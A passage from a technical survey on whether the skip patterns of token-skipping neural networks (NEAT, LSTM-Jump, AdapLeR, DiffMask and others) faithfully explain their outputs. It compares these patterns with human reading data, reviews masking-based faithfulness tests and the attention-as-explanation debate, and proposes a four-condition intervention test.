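Hahn and Keller also ran NEAT's reader and decoder on the words that people had fixated, instead of the words the gate chose. The results are perplexities, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4.5 means that the decoder was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely words.

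| Words the reader receives | Share of words | Predicting the next word | Reconstructing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 107 | 1.6 |
| NEAT's own choice | 60.4% | 180 | 4.5 |
| People's fixations, gaps in the recordings filled at random | 61.3% | 218 | 39 |
| People's fixations, gaps counted as fixations | 72.0% | 170 | 31 |
| The rarest words | 62.1% | 219 | 39 |
| A random choice | 62.1% | 333 | 56 |

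The fair comparison is between 4.5 and 39, because the reader receives almost the same number of words in both cases. The figure of 31 comes from a version in which the reader receives many more words. The network reconstructs the text no better with human fixations than with a simple preference for rare words.

The gap looks even larger on the whole objective. When the results are converted back into losses and a penalty of 5 per word read is added, NEAT's own pattern totals about 9.7 per word of text and the human pattern about 12.1. Reading every word would total 10.1, so by NEAT's standard the ten readers would have done better not to skip at all.

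This result shows that a skip pattern that works well for one system can work badly for another. It doesn't show that people read badly, because they glimpse many of the words they skip, whereas NEAT's reader receives an empty marker, and they weren't asked to reproduce the article afterwards. A network whose skips matched the human ones more closely might do worse at its own task.

Similarly, NEAT's word choices were only slightly more useful than random ones for predicting human reading times. Hahn and Keller used the reader's surprisal to predict how long people look at the words they fixate. Adding surprisal to a set of standard predictors improved the statistical fit by 980 when the reader received every word, by 867 when it received words chosen by NEAT, and by 832 when it received words chosen at random.

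### Why people skip

There is strong evidence that human skips don't mostly reflect what a reader needs from the text, which weakens the case for using them as a standard for a network. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* (Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings of 104 readers and 1.5 million words. A simple model that used only word length and the position of the eyes accounted for the vast majority of the explained variation in skipping. How predictable a word was, and how well readers could make it out in advance, hardly affected whether they skipped it, though both affected how long they looked at the words they fixated.

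An experiment on Chinese readers, *The influence of contextual constraint and word length on eye movement control*, supports the same conclusion. Context had a real but small effect, as readers skipped 36% of the target words when the context narrowed down what was coming and 32% when it didn't. They skipped 57% of one-character targets and 11% of three-character targets.

Word length may also partly explain the part-of-speech results, since conjunctions and determiners tend to be short. *Time for a Change* reanalysed part of an older experiment and found no clear evidence that readers skip grammatical words more than others, although its data were limited and the trend was in the expected direction.

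NEAT's skipping resembles people's, but the two differ in which word properties correlate most strongly with fixation. In people, the strongest correlation is with length (0.66), followed by frequency (−0.61) and surprisal (0.51). In NEAT, the order is frequency (−0.76), surprisal (0.72) and length (0.52). NEAT receives each word as a vector that doesn't explicitly encode its number of letters, so any link with length must be indirect, most likely through frequency. People and NEAT both skip "the", but people may do so largely because it is short, while NEAT may do so because it is common and easy to predict.

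### The same text with a different task

Human readers have no single skip pattern for a text either. *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention*, a 2017 conference talk by Hahn and Keller, described an experiment with 20 newspaper texts, each with one multiple-choice question. Ten people read each text before seeing the question, and ten others saw the question first.

| | Text first | Question first |
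|---|---|---|
| Words fixated | 50% | 34% |
| Average total time on a word | 338 ms | 263 ms |
| Questions answered correctly | 70% | 89% |

Readers who knew the question looked at fewer words, slowed down more at words in the correct answer, and gave better answers. To model this, Hahn and Keller replaced NEAT's decoder with a component that answers questions. They also gave the gate the question when modeling the readers who knew it. The gate's output helped predict reading times even after they accounted for surprisal. They later published this work in *Cognition* as *Modeling task effects in human reading with neural network-based attention* (2023).

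For a fair comparison, people and the network should have the same task. Most eye-tracking recordings come from people reading for general understanding, while a sentiment classifier only has to predict sentiment. If the classifier skips "Friday" and a person fixates on it, that may be because the person was reading to learn what happened.

*Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* extends the idea that the task determines where people look. In its four experiments, people read passages to answer questions, and attention weights in BERT and related models fit their reading patterns. But a good fit to human reading doesn't make attention a reliable guide to what a network needs for its own output, and the experiments with ERASER and TR-BERT showed that it can be a poor one.

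*Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* generalizes the trade-off. Its model expresses the task as a reward, and time pressure changes the value of speed relative to comprehension, much as a designer does by changing a skip penalty. The model predicts that non-native readers skip less because they know fewer words and predict upcoming words less well. A network with a poor vocabulary might similarly have a different skip pattern, even if the same words matter to the task.

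Some comparisons now estimate what influences eye movements instead of counting matching skips. For example, the evaluation of *Eyettention II*, a model of where and how long people look, estimates how strongly word length, frequency and surprisal each affect eight measures of eye movement, in people and in several models, for Chinese and English. This is more informative than a single accuracy score because it can distinguish a model that skips short words from one that skips predictable words. However, it only compares the models' behaviour with people's, and doesn't examine the computation behind an output.

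### Giving a network human reading times

A more direct test is to make a network do more computation on the words people spend longer reading. *Longer Fixations, More Computation* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2023) splits an LSTM's memory into twelve parts. Each word comes with a "duration" from 1 to 12 that sets how many parts it updates, so a word with duration 3 updates three parts and leaves the other nine unchanged. The design resembles Skim-RNN with twelve levels of skimming.

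The durations can come from a component trained on human eye movements or from one trained only on the network's task. Huang and colleagues compared both components with simpler rules on a standard task of predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles.

| Source of the durations | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Learned from the task | 70.5 |
| Maximum for every word | 72.9 |
| Longer for rarer words | 74.7 |
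| Predicted from human gaze | 75.7 |
| Random, but fixed for each word | 76.3 |
| Random | 77.3 |

Human-like durations scored 1.6 points higher than random ones, and learned durations scored 6.8 points higher than random ones. Updating everything for every word also worked better than following human gaze. However, learned durations have an advantage unrelated to picking the right words, because only they can adjust to the rest of the network during training.

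For sentiment analysis, Huang and colleagues used real human durations for each sentence instead of predicted ones. The LSTM labelled 83.3% of the sentences correctly with human durations and 85.5% with learned durations. A simpler recurrent network did better with human durations (81.3%) than with learned ones (80.1%). The dataset has only 1,000 sentences, and they conclude that no version was significantly better.

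The learned durations nevertheless look sensible. When trained on sentiment, the network gives long durations to words like "entertaining" and "horrible", and Huang and colleagues find some resemblance to human fixations. Rare words are an exception. People look at them longer because they take more effort to process, but a network with a limited vocabulary may replace them with a general symbol for unknown words, which contains almost no information. In that case, a short duration reflects what the network could use more accurately than a long, human-like one would.

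### Agreement with marked words

Human rationales avoid some problems of eye movements. An annotator who marks "superbly acted" as the reason for a positive label has judged the words by their bearing on the task, and their length shouldn't matter much. Modarressi and colleagues compared such rationales with the scores that AdapLeR uses to drop tokens. They used the film reviews in ERASER and two measures, which they computed at every layer:

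- Average precision measures how well the scores rank words. It is 1 if every word that people marked scores higher than every word they didn't mark.
- The false positive rate is the share of unmarked words that the method selects. For this measure, a word counted as selected if its score was above $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens.

The AdapLeR paper compares its method with three ways of scoring words in an ordinary fine-tuned BERT: saliency, raw attention weights and attention combined across layers. It plots the results but doesn't give the values. AdapLeR had a clearly lower false positive rate than the alternatives through most of the network, meaning it selected fewer words that people considered irrelevant, though attention reached a similar rate by the last layer. Saliency had higher average precision than AdapLeR at every layer, so it was better at ranking the words people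 had marked above the rest.

Modarressi and colleagues conclude that AdapLeR's rationales are "highly in line" with human ones. The false positive rate is weak evidence for this, because a method can lower it by selecting fewer words. Suppose people mark "superbly", "acted", "funny" and "moving" in the film review. A network that keeps only "funny" has a false positive rate of zero, while one that keeps all four words plus "slow" has a rate of one in ten, even though its selection is much closer to the human one.

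AdapLeR's training has this tendency because its adjustment for speed lowers every word's score and pushes more words below $1/n$. The saliencies from ordinary BERT had no such adjustment, so some of AdapLeR's advantage may come from the adjustment rather than from identifying important words more accurately. Reporting how many marked words each method selected would help settle this.

### What agreement can establish

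High agreement with people shows that a skip pattern is plausible. It can also show that a model and people are sensitive to the same properties of words. For example, NEAT and human readers both skip common, predictable words, although the causes may differ. These are the right things to test in a model of human reading, which is what Hahn and Keller wanted.

Agreement with human data can't establish faithfulness, because the score depends only on that data and the skip pattern $m$, not on how the model computes $\text{output} = g(m, k, r)$. Two networks could both keep "superbly", "acted" and "funny", with one using the meaning of these words and the other using traces of "Friday" in those words' hidden states. Both networks would get the same agreement score, but the skip pattern would be a reasonable explanation of only the first.

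On real data, the word-length rule predicts human fixations and skips more accurately overall than NEAT does, but it produces no output that its choices could explain. A skip pattern can therefore resemble human reading without explaining an output.

A skip pattern can disagree with human reading or annotations and still be faithful. If a network relies on cues that people would not use, a faithful explanation has to show those cues. Judging skip patterns by human agreement would penalize explanations in the cases where they would be most useful.

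### When the marked words are the only evidence

A defender of such comparisons can reply that people don't mark words arbitrarily. If the marked words contain the evidence that a task requires, an accurate network that ignored them would need another source of information. This is a good argument, and it can be made precise for some tasks. Suppose that no classifier can exceed 60% accuracy without the marked words and that a network reaches 90% with the full texts. Deleting the marked words from every text would reduce the network's accuracy to at most 60%, so it must change the network's output on at least 30% of the texts.

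Modarressi and colleagues provide evidence that human rationales contain enough information for a network to perform the task. In their experiment comparing saliency with attention, they also fine-tuned BERT on only the words that humans had marked. The experiment included a second task, MultiRC, in which the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct.

| Text available to BERT | Film reviews | MultiRC |
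|---|---|---|
| Complete text | 93.3% | 67.7% |
| Human rationale only | 96.7% | 76.6% |
| Same number of words, chosen by saliency | 92.3% | 66.4% |

The rationales work better than the whole text. One reason may be that they leave out distractions. Another may be that people mark the words that support the correct label, so their selection already depends on the answer. In the film review, they would mark "funny and moving" and leave out "slow at first", so a network that receives only the marked words gets the praise without the criticism. Human rationales can therefore encode the label too, and the 96.7% may partly reflect this.

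The reply also depends on the marked words being necessary, but these results show only that they are sufficient. Film reviews usually repeat their verdict in several places, so a network can ignore a marked phrase and rely on an unmarked one. Where the marked words are necessary, we can conclude from the network's accuracy alone that it uses them, without looking at the skip pattern.

Even then, a network may use only part of the evidence. One text in Hahn and Keller's experiment is about a recall of hummus. The question is in which state's store a random sample tested positive for Listeria, and the options are Michigan, Washington, Ohio and Georgia. A person would mark the sentence about the sample from a Michigan store. But Michigan is the only one of the four states in the passage, so a network could answer correctly by checking which option appears there. If that network kept the whole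 sentence and skipped the rest, its skip pattern would match the human rationale perfectly, even though it didn't use "random sample" or "Listeria" to choose its answer.

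## What happens when skipped tokens are changed, removed or restored

Changing words in the hummus passage could show whether the network's answer depends on them, which a comparison with human rationales could not. If the network still outputs "Michigan" after someone replaces "random sample" with "press release", its answer probably didn't depend on those words. Interventions like this are the most direct evidence on whether a skip pattern explains an output, but their results also need careful interpretation.

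### A task with a known answer

Yu and colleagues tested LSTM-Jump on an artificial task as well as on real text. The input is a row of whole numbers, and the first one gives the position of the answer, counting from zero:

> 4, 5, 1, 7, 6, 2

The first number is 4, so the answer is the number in position 4, which is 6. The other four numbers are irrelevant by design, whereas it is harder to be certain which words in a film review are irrelevant. Training directly on rows of 100 numbers was unlikely to work, so Yu and colleagues started with rows of 10 and lengthened them as accuracy improved.

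| Numbers in the row | LSTM-Jump: accuracy | LSTM-Jump: numbers read | Ordinary LSTM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 2.1 | 96% |
| 100 | 98% | 2.2 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 3.0 | 80% |

Accuracy is strong evidence here because the input contains no redundancy. There are 100 possible answers, so a network that hadn't read the right number would seldom guess it. LSTM-Jump is right 98% of the time after reading 2.2 numbers out of 100, so it must nearly always jump straight from the first number to the answer, which it can do only if the first number determines the length of the jump.

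The first number therefore affects the output through the jump. Suppose an experimenter changes the 4 to a 3. The network reads 3, jumps three places, lands on 7 and outputs 7. Now suppose the experimenter makes the same change but forces the network to jump four places, as it did before, so it reads 3 and then 6. A jump leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the network ends in the same state as it would for a row with a 6 in position 3. The correct output for that row is 6, so a network that has learned the task outputs 6.

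| First number | Jump | Lands on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 (forced) | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 (forced) | 7 | 7 |

The output depends on the jump, whatever the first number is, so the skip decision is part of how the network computes its answer as well as a way to save time. A skip pattern that marks positions 0 and 4 as processed is accurate, but it doesn't show that one number determined where the network jumped and the other supplied the answer.

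Tokens that are irrelevant to a task may still influence a model's output. The ordinary LSTM's accuracy falls to 80% on rows of 1,000 numbers, ten times longer than any in training, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the useless numbers interfere with its prediction.

### DiffMask and the problem of hindsight

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, present DiffMask, a method for explaining a model whose training is already complete. For each layer, it looks for input tokens that the model could have done without, judging only by the information in the hidden states up to that layer. It works in four steps:

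1. The model processes the text as usual, and DiffMask saves the hidden states.
2. At each layer, a small classifier receives the hidden states so far and gives every token a vote $v_i$, which is 1 for keeping the token and 0 for masking it. A single 0 is enough to mask the token, so the mask at layer $\ell$ is $z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$.
3. DiffMask replaces the input vector of each masked token with a learned baseline vector $b$, which gives $\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\,b$.
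4. The model processes the altered input from the beginning and produces a new output $\hat{y}$.

The classifiers and the baseline vector learn to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the new output close to the old one:

$$\min \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y \,\|\, \hat{y}) \le m$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs and $m$ is the largest difference allowed. During training, the votes are random numbers that can be exactly zero but still let gradients through. The model's own weights never change.

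DiffMask's classifiers resemble Transkimmer's gates, but a word they mask is absent from every layer of the second run, even if they chose it using the hidden states of the fifth layer. When Transkimmer drops "Friday" at the fifth layer, the word has already taken part in the first four. DiffMask's mask therefore supports a stronger claim, that the model can produce nearly the same output without receiving the word.

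To test DiffMask against a known explanation, De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to compare counts of digits. Given a row of digits and a query such as "8 and 1", the network determines whether the row contains more 8s than 1s, and it is right more than 99% of the time. Its first layer combines each digit with the query, and a recurrent layer then processes the results. They found that the first layer clearly separates the digits in the query from the rest, and concluded that this layer filters and the recurrent layer counts. For this query, the correct explanation at the first layer's output gives equal weight to every 8 and every 1, and none to the other digits.

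A common alternative is to search for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the output. When the 8s are in the majority, this search keeps a single 8, because one 8 is more than no 1s. The network would give the same answer for that one digit, but it reached its answer on the full row by counting. The search shows only that the other digits could be removed without changing the answer. Someone who reads its result as an explanation wrongly assumes that those digits had no influence, an error De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias.

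Using only the input vectors, DiffMask keeps every digit, because those vectors don't show which digits the query is about. One layer later, it keeps exactly the 8s and 1s. Its average distance from the correct explanation is 0.00, compared with 0.27 for the smallest set and 0.18 to 0.27 for three other methods. De Cao and colleagues designed the network so that counting could not happen in the first layer, which made it easier to explain than real models, whose layers don't divide the work so neatly.

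Hindsight bias also appears on real text. For a question about where a football team practised before the Super Bowl, the smallest set contains only the answer, "Stanford University", and none of the question. A pruned transformer could produce an equally misleading skip pattern without any search. Its later gates can drop all the digits once its early layers have counted them, so the pattern at those later layers would show none of the digits that determined the answer.

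### Tokens that look empty

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to two BERT models and found that punctuation, which skipping networks often pass over, can matter a great deal. How much it matters depends on the task and on whether one masks the token itself or its hidden state.

On film reviews, the model did not need any of the determiners, pronouns or punctuation in the input. It also did not need the classification token or the separator, a special token that marks the end of the text. With 46.3% of the input tokens masked, its F1 score rose slightly, from 37.9 to 38.3.

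A second version of DiffMask leaves the input unchanged and replaces hidden states partway through the network, so only the later layers lose access to them. In this version, the classification token and the separator were the most important tokens. The classification token's importance is unsurprising because the label comes from its final state. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the separator matters because its hidden state collects information from the rest of the sentence.

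The separator is therefore dispensable as an input but important as a place to store information. A pruned transformer's gates act on hidden states, so they may keep a token because of information it has collected from other tokens. For example, if the network keeps a full stop in a film review until the ninth layer, the full stop's hidden state may contain information from the phrase "superbly acted". However, the evidence for this kind of storage comes from a special token, and ordinary punctuation may behave differently.

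In the question-answering model, punctuation matters in the input too. DiffMask usually masks it only after the 17th of the model's 24 layers, later than any other part of speech. De Cao and colleagues suggest that punctuation helps the model find where sentences begin and end, which it needs for locating an answer but not for judging sentiment. DiffMask masks conjunctions and prepositions almost immediately, probably because BERT can infer them when they are missing. A rule that treats all short, common tokens as uninformative would therefore be roughly right about conjunctions in this model but wrong about punctuation.

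### Deleting words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test an explanation by removing words from the input. Another version of the same idea masks words one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model's label changes. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, call the resulting score fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{C_k}{n_k}$$

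$K$ is the number of texts, $n_k$ is the number of tokens in text $k$, and $C_k$ is the number of tokens masked before the label changes. If the label changes after two of ten tokens are masked, the text scores 0.8. If the label never changes, the text scores 0.

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training. For each model, they ranked the words by integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

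| Dataset | F1: BERT | F1: RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT | Fidelity: RoBERTa | Label never changed: BERT | Label never changed: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3% | 5.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8% | 72.2% | 5.5% | 14.0% |

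On the Wikipedia comments, the two models perform almost equally well, but one's fidelity score is more than twice the other's. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and a harmless comment usually stays harmless when words are missing. Keeping the same label may therefore be a strength of RoBERTa, even though it counts as a fault in the explanation under the fidelity score.

Masked text is also unlike ordinary training data. In an example from Crothers and colleagues, a model gives the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 71.7%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raises it to 94.8%. The comprehensiveness score, which measures the drop in probability, would be 0.27 after three words and 0.04 after five, so masking more words makes the explanation look worse. On SST-2, masking only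 two words moved the model's internal representations far from those of normal sentences.

*Robust Infidelity* concludes that such scores can be used to compare different explanations of one model but should not be used to compare different models. It cites earlier research in which models with the same architecture and similar accuracy, but different random starting weights, got very different scores. So if Transkimmer had a higher comprehensiveness score than AdapLeR, that would not show that Transkimmer's skip pattern is more faithful.

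Skipping networks have an advantage in these tests because they have trained with some tokens missing. A network that has learned to drop "Friday" after the fourth layer is trained to work without it from the fifth layer on, but not from the first, as it must when the word is deleted from the input. It also isn't trained to work without the words its gate normally keeps, which are the words comprehensiveness removes. Sufficiency is therefore usually the safer measure for such a network.

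### Training a model to cope with missing words

A method called ROAR avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by training a new one on the masked texts. It masks the supposedly important tokens throughout a dataset, retrains the model and checks whether it performs worse than a model trained with the same number of random tokens masked. The test can miss important tokens when other tokens carry similar information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so the new model may do just as well even if the old one relied on "great".

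In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this with Recursive ROAR. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, recompute the importance of the remaining tokens and mask the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should be next. Their score compares the drop in performance with the drop from random masking. It is 0% if the explanation does no better than chance and 100% if the first step removes everything useful.

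Retraining on masked text can also mislead, because the choice of masked words can reveal the label, much as it does in encoding. For example, if an explanation marks "bad" as important in negative reviews but not in positive ones, masking removes the word only from the negative reviews. A new model can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more.

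They also acknowledge that Recursive ROAR evaluates a type of model, not a particular trained one. If a skipping network passes over "Friday" and a new network does equally well without ever receiving the word, then networks of that type don't need it for the task. But the word may still have influenced the first network's output.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, the later paper by Madsen and colleagues, instead prepares the model in advance by fine-tuning RoBERTa on both complete and masked texts. Half the texts in each training batch are masked, each one at a rate chosen randomly between 0% and 100%. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on complete texts. When every token was masked, ordinary models did worse than always predicting the most common label, but the models trained with masking did not.

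They also compare the model's internal values on each masked text with those on validation texts, using a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs. The test often flagged masked texts as unfamiliar after ordinary fine-tuning, but almost never after the special training. The test can't prove that an input is familiar, but the results of masking are easier to trust when the masked texts pass it.

On SST-2, ranking words by their gradients gave a score of 40%, while ranking them by how much the output changed when each word was masked on its own gave 171%. The score can exceed 100% because removing only the words that support the correct label can push the model towards the opposite label, which is worse than having no words at all.

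Designers could train a skipping network in the same way, by masking random tokens while the gate learns. An experimenter could then remove kept or skipped tokens without giving the network inputs very different from its training data. But this training might also change what the gate learns to skip, so the results might not apply to a network trained in the usual way.

### The dispute over attention

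PoWER-BERT and Learned Token Pruning select tokens by the attention they receive, and DeepSeek's indexer is trained to imitate attention. Their skip patterns therefore raise an older question, whether high attention shows that a token mattered to the output. Researchers first tested this on recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. In these models, an LSTM processes the text in both directions, the attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the model classifies the text from the weighted average.

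In the first of three kinds of test in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with both the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in the output when a word is left out, two other measures of a word's importance. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with the change in output, where 1 means perfect agreement. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65.

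Jain and Wallace next shuffled the attention weights 100 times without changing the hidden states. The output often changed little, even when one word had originally received much of the attention. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original attention was highest on "waste" and the new attention was highest on "was", but the output stayed at 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. They conclude that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the output would be misleading.

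In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the attention usually did change the output, probably because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis. Attention is more likely to show where the evidence is when that evidence is concentrated in a few words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items at the attention layer by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Removing the item with the most attention usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the texts in their main results, neither removal changed the label. They then removed items in order of attention until the label changed, and did the same in order of gradient. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

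Serrano and Smith trace part of the problem to the LSTM-like encoder, which spreads information from a few words over many hidden states. When the encoder could combine only neighbouring words, the label changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder at all, attention did about as well as gradients. Transformer layers also mix information, so attention scores from later layers may have the same problem.

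In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply to Jain and Wallace that finding other attention weights with the same output doesn't show that the original weights are unfaithful. Jain and Wallace had imposed the other weights on the network, which might never have produced them itself. Madsen and colleagues report that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to make the same predictions with very different weights, and found that the weights could not change much without harming performance. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Pruthi and others that found the opposite, but they object that training for a different goal creates a different model, so neither experiment measures the faithfulness of attention in the original one.

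Their own results with Recursive ROAR don't justify either defending or rejecting attention in general. The table gives the scores for recurrent classifiers.

| Dataset | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 66.5% | 11.4% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.5% | −13.9% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| SST (film reviews) | 15.7% | 37.8% |
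| Anemia (hospital records) | 7.6% | 4.9% |

By 2022, the evidence suggested that attention should be judged separately for each model and task. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns. Madsen and colleagues did not score attention in RoBERTa, because its many heads and layers give no single ranking of the words. Their results therefore can't show whether PoWER-BERT's attention scores measure importance well.

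The dispute also suggests that a network may have relied on the tokens it kept even if an alternative skip pattern gives the same output. For example, it might output "positive" whether it keeps "superbly" and "acted" or "funny" and "moving". An alternative pattern is better evidence if the gate would produce it for some real text.

### A test with four conditions

Jain and Wallace's experiments come close to a direct test of skip patterns. They changed the attention while keeping the hidden states fixed, measured the effect of the input while keeping the attention fixed, and left out a word while letting everything else change. The test proposed below combines these three interventions for skipped tokens and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

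Let $F(x, m)$ be the output for text $x$ when the network uses skip pattern $m$, and let $m(x)$ be the pattern that its gate chooses for that text. The experimenter changes one or more skipped words to get a second text, $x'$, and then runs the network four times:

| | Pattern from the original text | Pattern from the changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | $A = F(x, m(x))$ | $C = F(x, m(x'))$ |
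| Changed words | $B = F(x', m(x))$ | $D = F(x', m(x'))$ |

$A$ and $D$ are ordinary runs. In $B$ and $C$, the experimenter overrides the gate. $C$ runs the original words with the skip pattern from the changed text, because recomputing the pattern for the original words would only repeat $A$.

The difference $B - A$ measures direct influence, the effect of changing the words while keeping the skip pattern fixed. In a pruned transformer, this influence could pass through attention in earlier layers. The difference $C - A$ measures the effect of changing the pattern while keeping the words fixed, and $D - A$ is the total effect. The remainder, $D - B - C + A$, is the part of the total that appears only when the words and the pattern change together.

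Suppose Structural-Jump-LSTM skips "slow" in the film review but would read "dreadful" in its place. With invented probabilities for "positive", the four runs might give:

| Run | Word | Treatment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | slow | skipped | 0.96 |
| $B$ | dreadful | skipped | 0.96 |
| $C$ | slow | read | 0.91 |
| $D$ | dreadful | read | 0.40 |

Direct influence is necessarily zero in this design because a skipped word leaves the LSTM's state unchanged. Reading "slow" lowers the probability by 0.05, while replacing it with "dreadful" lowers the probability by 0.56 in total. The remaining 0.51 comes from the gate letting "dreadful" through and the LSTM then processing it. An ordinary replacement test would measure only the total effect, so someone could wrongly conclude that the network had used "slow" while skipping it.

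Five combinations of results are especially informative:

| $B$ compared with $A$ | $C$ compared with $A$ | $D$ compared with $A$ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | This change reveals no influence |
| Different | Same | Different | The skipped words influence the output directly |
| Same | Different | Different | The skipped words influence the output through the gate |
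| Same | Same | Different | The effect needs both the new words and the new pattern, as when the gate admits a changed word |
| Different | Different | Same | The direct influence and the influence through the gate cancel out |

The selector that used punctuation as a code would give the third result. Changing "but not good" to "and very good" while keeping the comma would leave the output negative, and restoring the original words while keeping the full stop would make the output positive. But the third result doesn't prove that a selector is using a code, because a skipped word can also affect which informative words the network keeps.

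The result is more trustworthy if the experimenter replaces words instead of deleting them, because the positions in the two texts then still match. The replacements should make natural sentences, and the experimenter should try several, since a network's output may be the same for "slow" and "long" but change for "dreadful". If a gate makes random choices, as in LSTM-Jump, all four runs need the same random draws.

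Some gates do more than choose tokens. A router in Mixture-of-Depths also multiplies a layer's result by the router's score, and TokenGate uses its scores again in later attention steps. If the experimenter fixes the choice of tokens but lets the scores change, $B - A$ will include some of the gate's influence. In a language model, the experimenter also has to keep the text generated so far the same, because one different word can change all later selections.

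Runs $B$ and $C$ combine one text with a pattern from another, a pairing the network may rarely encounter. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to imposed attention weights therefore applies here, although the gate did choose each pattern for a real text. A useful control is to replace "slow" with "unhurried" and exchange the patterns in the same way. If this changes the output as much as the exchange with "dreadful" does, the network may be reacting to the unfamiliar pairing.

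Restoring a skipped word, unlike changing it, tests whether the decision to skip it affected the output. The experimenter leaves the text unchanged and forces the network to process the word. When LSTM-Jump stops after two words of "Superbly acted, but the plot is a mess", replacing "mess" with "triumph" changes nothing in any of the four runs, but forcing the network to read on might turn its output from positive to negative. If it does, the decision to skip "mess" affected the original output, even though the word itself did not.

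A change in output after a token is restored is harder to interpret if the network has adapted to missing tokens. Anagnostidis and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to work with a shortened cache. If restoring "Friday" to that cache changed the output, the word might have supplied useful information, or its key and value might have disrupted a layer that normally runs without them. Restoring several unrelated words in the same way would help separate these explanations.
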